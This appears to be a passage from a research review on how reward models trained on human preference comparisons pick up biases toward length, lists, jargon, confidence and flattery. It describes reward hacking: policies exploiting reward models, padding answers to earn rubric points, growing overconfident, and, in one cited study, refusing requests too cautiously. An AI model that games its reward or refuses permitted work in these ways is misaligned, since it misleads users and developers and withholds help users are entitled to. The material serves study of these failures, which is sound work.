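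Borda counts can go against the majority. Suppose raters rank three answers about coffee: a short accurate one, a long one, and a worse version of the long one. 60% rank them in that order. The other 40% put the long answer first, its worse version second and the short answer last. The long answer gets the highest Borda count, even though most raters prefer the short one.

| Answer | Share won against the short answer | Share won against the long answer | Share won against the worse long answer | Total |
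|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Long | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Worse long | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Most raters prefer the short answer to the long one, but the Bradley–Terry fit scores the long answer about 0.3 points higher and predicts that it would beat the short one 58% of the time. The long answer scores higher because it also beats a third answer, which is a worse version of itself. Without that third answer, the short one would lead by 0.41 points. The other answers in the dataset can therefore affect what a reward model learns about length, even if no rater changes their mind.

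The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much each user gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of value each from reading about it and the other 20% gain ten. The average gain is 1.2 units, but answers that include the information lose four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the 20% gained only two units, users would make the same choices, but the average would be −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right.

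Researchers have proved that no method can always rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for choosing between whole AI models. That result covers any training method that uses only "better" and "worse" labels. In ratings of AI answers, a false claim about blood pressure that could harm a few users therefore counts for no more than a slight dislike of short paragraphs.

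These results show what can happen. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if hidden context affects all answers in the same way, like ordinary random error, the scores usually rank answers by average value. They add that average value is not always the safer guide, since it gives great weight to people with the most extreme preferences. But an unsettled criterion is unlikely to affect all answers in the same way, and it should matter most where the answers differ in length or tone.

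Researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's published comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets gets no information about which criterion each rater used. The researchers then had reward models score pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a system into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness preferences scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

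They then trained models to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data and 77% with the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A developer can treat a drop like this as a warning that raters are using different criteria, though it doesn't show which criteria. Judging answers by the low end of their range also made the model trained on both datasets less likely to prefer harmful responses, cutting the rate to 13% in the best version, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

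### Ratings filtered by limited attention

Hidden context explains how ratings can mislead when raters have different aims. Ratings can also mislead when everyone has the same aim but can't see the relevant difference. Xing (2026) models this case in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which the Bradley–Terry model treats as the score gap. "Value" is how the rater would judge an answer after considering everything relevant under the intended criterion. "Attention" is how much the difference in value affects the choice. "Default" is a tendency to choose one answer for other reasons, such as its format or position on the screen.

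A nearly even split can mean that two answers are close in quality or that a large difference between them is hard to see. If one answer is better by 0.2 and attention is 1, the log-odds are their product, 0.2, and the better answer wins 55% of the time. If it is better by 2 and attention is 0.1, it also wins 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model treats the answers as close in both cases.

The default causes a different problem, which is that the 44% from the worked example could also arise if every rater wanted accuracy on every prompt. If the accurate answer is better by 2, attention is 0.1, and the long answer's appearance gives it an advantage of 0.44, the log-odds of choosing the accurate answer are (0.1 × 2) − 0.44 = −0.24. The accurate answer again wins 44% of the time, so the reward model learns the same gap and the policy ends up the same, even though the criterion is settled.

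Making checking easier would probably help much more in this version than on the unsettled prompts in the original. In this version, raising attention to 1 would lift the accurate answer's share to 83%.

Xing shows that the Bradley–Terry model can fit such data perfectly when attention is the same for every pair and each answer has its own fixed amount of pull. The fitted score is then the answer's value multiplied by attention, plus the answer's pull. A habit of favouring a familiar format therefore becomes part of the reward, and it can't be detected from how well the model fits.

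When raters' attention varies between pairs, the fitted reward model can get the ranking wrong even if raters have no default. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. A is written in dense technical prose, so raters struggle to compare it with the others. B and C are written plainly, so raters can easily see that B is better than C.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Better answer wins |
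|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

Raters choose the better answer more often in every pairing, so A beats both B and C. But the fitted scores put B first, at about 0.33, with A at about 0.27 and C at 0. B ranks first because its Borda count, the sum of its win rates, is 1.10, while A's is 1.05. No set of scores could reproduce all three pairings. A leads B by 0.1 and B leads C by 0.5, so A should lead C by 0.6, but raters' choices put that lead at 0.1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) similarly notes that comparisons show how often each answer wins, and that a single score per answer may be unable to represent this.

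Even a more flexible reward model could not determine the values of the answers from these ratings, because any values and any level of attention fit the ratings exactly if the default for each pair is set to whatever is left over. If there were no defaults, the majority choice in each pair would identify the better answer, though not how much better it is. The experiments on length and confidence make the assumption of no defaults hard to defend.

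Collecting more ratings doesn't readily make up for low attention either. Even when raters have no default to fall back on, finding out which of two answers is better takes about a hundred times as many ratings if attention falls to a tenth, because the information in each rating is proportional to the square of attention. If attention falls to zero, the ratings carry no information, however many are collected.

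Xing looked for signs of these distortions in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of AI systems from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two systems. Giving each system a single score left 4.2% of the results unexplained, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). This is evidence of some kind of misfit, but weaker evidence that limited attention caused it, because the votes pool many people and prompts and hidden context could also have produced it. The result was also not significant when ties counted as half a win. The misfit was small, so a single score predicts people's choices in these votes quite well, but it is harder to determine what that score measures.

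### Extra data that would separate the readings

Developers can learn more by changing what they collect. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what two additions to the data would achieve. If raters split evenly on a pair of answers, they may all be choosing erratically, they may belong to two camps with firm and opposite views, or none of them may be able to judge. Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases. A developer might average out erratic choices, offer the two camps different answers, and ask for better information if nobody can judge.

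Having raters judge the same answers twice shows whether they disagree because they fall into firm camps or because they choose erratically. If raters are split evenly between two firm camps, different raters disagree half the time, but each rater makes the same choice both times. If everyone chooses erratically, one rater's two choices differ as often as two raters' choices do. A "cannot judge" option can separate erratic choices from an inability to judge, which repeat ratings can't do.

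That option matters especially if people who can't judge tend to pick the longer answer. In the earlier example, the accurate answer wins 44% of the time. If 30% of all ratings come from people who can't judge and default to length, the remaining 70% split 44 to 26 in favour of the accurate answer. With the extra option, the developer would find that 63% of those able to judge preferred the accurate answer. Without it, as Saravanan and colleagues show, the developer can't even tell which answer those able to judge favour, unless they already know how many people couldn't judge and which way they leaned.

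Only raters who realise that they cannot judge will use the option. Someone who has substituted a confident tone for accuracy without noticing has no reason to use it, and repeat ratings will not identify them either. Ghafouri and colleagues add that consistency checks cannot detect raters who each interpret "helpful" consistently but differently from one another, and that detecting them would require several items on the same quality, linked to each rater, or interviews about how raters read the instructions.

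Stated criteria and checked facts address these cases more directly. The table lists the expected results under each interpretation of a preference for longer answers.

| Extra data | Raters value length | Raters use length as a stand-in for accuracy | Longer answers are more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater judges the pair again | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Raters can answer "cannot judge" | Few use it | Many use it, if they notice that they are guessing | Few use it, if they can see the difference |
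| Instructions say that only accuracy counts | Length loses influence | Length keeps its influence while checking is hard | Longer answers still win |
| Raters see checked facts before choosing | Length still decides between equally accurate answers | Length loses its influence | The checks favour the longer answers |

The last row best distinguishes the readings. The checks show how well length predicts accuracy, and the raters' response to them shows whether they wanted length itself or were only using it as a stand-in for accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues likewise say that distinguishing relevant from irrelevant features more finely requires interventions, trusted labels or further assumptions.

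Whether raters state their criteria before or after choosing also matters. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters did not notice when researchers swapped their expressed preferences. It recommends that people state their criteria before they choose, which would prevent them from fitting their reasons to the choice afterwards.

Rating software could easily record how long each choice takes, which would be useful data. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their response times contained information about the size of the difference, while their choices contained almost none. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, a quick choice between two long answers may only mean that the rater didn't read them.

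Developers can also ask raters whether an answer meets a fixed standard, to learn how good they think it is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two such standards are enough to determine both an answer's average score and the spread around it, provided that the scores follow a bell curve. Comparisons alone don't determine the scale of the average or the spread.

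A developer needn't collect all this for every pair. Saravanan and colleagues would use ordinary forced choices for most of the data and repeat ratings for a smaller sample. But even with complete data, the developer would still have to make an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If raters prefer the long answer at first and the short one after seeing the fact-checks, the ratings don't determine which choice to train on. Someone has to decide to use the informed choice, though few raters would object to that.

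## What trained reward models and tuned systems actually favour

A reward model whose training data doesn't separate length from quality might still reward quality. Researchers check this by comparing its scores for two answers that differ in a single feature, or by training a policy with it and seeing how the policy's answers change.

### Training on length alone

In an early study, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that longer answers accounted for most of the reward a small language model gained in training. They trained the model with reward models built from three sets of preferences, one of which came from WebGPT, a project in which people compared long answers to questions. Training on the WebGPT set raised the average length of an answer from 100 tokens to 230 (a token is a word or part of one), and the reward model's scores rose as well. But when the researchers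 compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

They then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|

On the WebGPT questions, the policy trained on length beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On a set of conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%.

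OpenAI models judged these comparisons in place of humans, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves favour length. That can't fully explain the results, because the length-trained policy's answers to the WebGPT questions averaged only 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won just 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for changing the policy too much kept it from lengthening its answers through repetition, so it had to add description instead.

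Nobody rated the conversations. A language model wrote both answers in each pair under different instructions, such as to be unhelpful, and those instructions determined which answer counted as better. Length still accounted for about 73% of the gain in reward on this set. A reward model can therefore come to depend heavily on length even without raters who are unsure what "better" means.

On WebGPT, where people chose the better answer, the reward model agreed with them on 61.5% of test pairs. Balancing the training data by length reduced agreement to 52.6%, barely above chance. Either the model had learned to rely mostly on length, or balancing also removed examples it needed.

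### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Later tests cover more features, and some include human judgments of the same answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they were longer, took the form of lists, contained more technical terms, were vaguer or flattered the user. The model then rewrote each altered answer to remove the feature. The study compared these two versions, so any other traces of rewriting should appear in both. In one example about exercise, the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure and the altered one "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority counted as the human preference.

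Four reward models and three general-purpose models judged the same pairs. They favoured the altered answer more than 60% of the time, and their choice conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that conflict is noise, because a panel of three often misses what most people prefer. If 70% of people would choose one answer, a panel of three will choose the other about 22% of the time.

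Reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs. The experiments on polish left open whether people prefer a list to much the same content in prose. They do seem to, at least in answers to one-sentence questions. The reward models' training data also favoured structure. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. Raters may have found lists easier to use or taken them as a sign of care, and the win rate doesn't show whether they had a settled criterion.

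Reward models favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did, and their preferences differed from people's on more than half of the pairs for these two features. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. Raters' choices don't fully explain this difference, since an answer with jargon beat one without it only 54.4% of the time in the training sample.

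Part of the excess may arise because the test records only which answer scores higher, however small the margin. If jargon wins 54.4% of otherwise equal comparisons, a reward model that learns this perfectly will score the jargon answer about 0.18 points higher, and the test will record a preference for jargon every time.

But people leaned slightly against the altered answers on average, so a reward model that only exaggerated their preferences would not favour those answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. In ordinary comparisons, jargon may also come with expertise, so raters could choose an answer for its expertise while the reward model learns to score jargon higher.

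The reward models chose the answer altered to add flattery about as often as people did, or less often. The general-purpose models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human raters with such judges would add a bias that these people did not have.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which an answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The retrained models disagreed with people less often over vagueness (down 22.8 percentage points) and jargon (down 17.1). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features the reward models had not favoured more than people did before retraining.

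### Length and hedging in newer reward models

Developers have been trying for several years to remove reward models' preference for length, and some models are now biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent and close to the best available. For school maths problems, they collected wrong answers, correct answers of similar length (171 words on average) and wordier correct answers (477 words). An unbiased reward model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or wordy. The oldest of the five did better when the correct answer was wordy. Several of the newer ones did worse, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

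On general requests, however, most of the newer reward models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues used the same five models to score 64 answers to each of 512 such requests. For three of the four newer models, the correlation between length and score among answers to the same request was 0.07 to 0.13. Making a correct maths solution nearly three times as long adds little, but a longer answer to an open request may contain more that the user wants.

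All five models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised expressions of doubt. The study compared answers beginning "The answer is…" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When both versions were wrong, every model favoured the direct one. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average.

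The test used the same hedge for right and wrong answers, and the models penalised it in both cases. Scoring a direct correct answer above a hedged one is reasonable, but training on these scores would give a policy little incentive to express doubt, even when it was likely to be wrong.

The result resembles Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters reported fewer errors in assertive answers. But this test involved no people, so it can't show whether the tendency is stronger in the models than in people, or how the raters who supplied the training data understood "better".

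On questions they could otherwise get right, the reward models also favoured a user's mistaken suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing a single direction from a model's internal activity greatly reduced the penalty for hedging, with almost no loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. The same method failed to fix agreement with mistaken users, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right.

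### A small number of biased examples

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how much biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer a format such as lists or bold text. They removed every comparison containing the format from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer used the format, and tested the resulting model on pairs of answers that were identical except for the format.

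| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The original dataset had about 71,600 comparisons, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% about 500. Policies trained with the biased reward models also used more lists and bold text, although the starting model already used both often.

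The design made it easy for the reward model to learn a bias toward lists. The remaining data gave no evidence against lists, and in the added pairs only the list could explain the label. In ordinary ratings, an answer with a list usually differs from its rival in other ways too, and some answers with lists lose. Still, if most raters are indifferent to lists, a few who choose the list whenever they can't decide might have a large effect on the reward model. The researchers chose the labels themselves, so the experiment cannot show that real raters behave this way.

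Zhang and colleagues also report that format mattered less in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following separately. They suggest that scoring specific qualities may have helped, which would fit the idea that raters rely less on surface cues when the criterion is clearer. Their figures only partly support this. In UltraFeedback, lists appeared in 34.5% of preferred answers and 27.9% of rejected ones, a gap of 6.6 points. The gap was 7.2 points in votes on Chatbot Arena, where people gave a single overall judgement. The gaps for bold text differed more, at 0.5 points in UltraFeedback and 3.1 in Chatbot Arena. But the two datasets had different judges and different answers, so scoring specific qualities may not be the reason.

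### Removing one cue can strengthen another

If a reward model favours length, a developer can subtract points for it, but Lamparth and colleagues show that this can push the policy towards another surface cue, an effect they call *reward bias substitution*. This differs from attribute substitution, which happens in people's judgements.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 600 steps with one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. They adjusted the reward as follows:

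adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens ÷ 100)

Here λ sets the size of the length penalty. The researchers used values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | Starting model | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
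| Calibration error (mismatch between confidence and accuracy) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the policy also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions, and its stated confidence became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the penalty had worked.

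Confidence and accuracy stayed at about their starting levels without the penalty, so training on the reward model alone did not cause the changes. Hosking and colleagues had reported preliminary evidence from Llama 2 that such training makes answers more assertive. The run without the penalty did not reproduce this, though it was short and measured stated confidence rather than tone.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which adds words and already lowers reward model scores. Fein and colleagues' results make this plausible, but Lamparth's team did not directly test whether the policy was responding more to the reward for confidence.

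The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase, and confidence rose only slightly. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. It isn't clear why a reward for sounding sure would make a model worse at trivia, so the penalty may have directly caused some of the fall. The experiment used one reward model, one policy and one set of training requests, so results may differ with other combinations.

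Policies can also exploit reward models in ways other than sounding confident. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a length penalty still exploited the reward model late in training, by refusing requests too cautiously. They also cite an audit of their own experiment's reward model that examined 17 features. The reward model favoured ten that a strong AI judge disliked, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words.

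Raters are unlikely to think triple spaces improve an answer, whether or not they have a settled criterion. The experiment on length also started from a finished reward model, and the researchers supplied the penalty, so its results could have occurred even if every rater behind the training data had a settled criterion.

### Why standard tests miss the shift

Tests of reward models usually use a fixed collection of answers. A trained policy generates new answers, which may combine length, confidence and accuracy differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection can reliably distinguish a successful fix from one that shifts the bias or does harm by overcorrecting, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it.

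The case they use in the proof is fairly simple. The reward is the sum of length, a second surface cue such as confidence, and true quality, and all three follow bell curves in the starting policy's answers. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained policy as follows:

- change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence) ÷ β
- change in quality = −cov(length, quality) ÷ β

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive when two features tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. As before, β is the strength of the penalty for changing the policy.

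Suppose that the starting policy's longer answers contain more hedging and are also better. Length then covaries negatively with confidence and positively with quality, so removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident and its answers worse. If another starting policy's longer answers are no more hedged and slightly worse, removing that reward leaves confidence unchanged and improves quality. Both covariances depend on the starting policy's own answers, so a test on answers from other sources can give identical results in the two cases.

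The researchers found a related problem in a published method for correcting length bias. The method adjusts scores so that they hardly vary with length across a collection of requests. It reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But a system that picks the best of 64 answers compares only answers to the same request. Within requests, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and its sign reversed in several models.

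Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another cue. Twelve showed that trained systems or selected answers had improved, but did not track all the other cues that might have changed. The researchers recommend using the corrected reward model to train a policy or select its answers, then measuring length, confidence and agreement with users alongside correctness. They also recommend testing at least two starting policies, because the same correction can help one and harm another.

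### Written scoring guides as rewards

Scoring guides might avoid some of these problems because they state what earns points. Tests on fixed answers are fairly encouraging. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that judging with automatically written guides was less prone to length bias than traditional reward models. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), making wrong answers longer or adding formatting still lowered the accuracy of judges using guides, most sharply in chat and safety. Better-constructed guides reduced the effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

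A scoring guide is easier to exploit when it is used for training, because the model can learn which points are easy to get. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such guides to train a language model on medical and scientific questions, with another model as the judge. A weak judge gave many undeserved points. By the end of medical training, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, up from 39% near the start. With a stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

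Medical training with the stronger judge did not solve the problem. When the panel used the guides, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests. Without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Answers had grown during training from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

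The content of the guides is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. The legal guides in *JudgmentBench* had a similar weakness, since they gave credit for merely mentioning a point.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the second set of judgements as "rubric-free", but the panel still had detailed instructions. It had to score five qualities, including conciseness, and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The two verdicts therefore partly reflect different written criteria. The fall in factual correctness also depends on how errors are counted. Higher scores on the guides went with more factual claims and more false ones, but hardly at all with a larger share of false claims. All the judges were AI models,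 and the researchers ran each training configuration only once.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), medical training raised a small model's score on detailed checklists from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria from doctors, such as whether the answer clearly stated the need for emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria. The paper attributes much of the harm to scoring answers by adding up points, since in a weighted sum a reminder to drink water can help make up for missing an emergency.

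Before training anything, the researchers could see the problem by editing the original model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Just rephrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point.

Training had made the answers four times as long, but cutting them by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria about the same, so length was not the main fault. Grouping the same checklist items, and crediting a group only if the answer met every item in it, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also withholds credit from a group if the answer makes a serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

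Other researchers have changed how they score answers with the guide. *ConRub-Med* (2026) subtracts points for incorrect content, so adding material can lower the score. Its policy wrote the shortest answers of the versions compared, and this scoring method did better on medical tests than yes-or-no marking, 51.5 to 49.3. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step to make it harder for the policy to rely on a fixed template.

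The failures with written guides also show that training can reinforce surface cues even when the criterion is explicit and no human rater is choosing between answers. They are not evidence of whether the people who supplied ordinary preference data had a settled criterion.

The harm in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not extend to every kind of task. Without a guide, two AI judges nearly always preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's, and they also preferred its dialogue, though less consistently. On science they disagreed, with one strongly favouring the trained model and the other the original. Medical answers may suffer more because they often depend on one decision, and other good advice cannot make up for getting it wrong.
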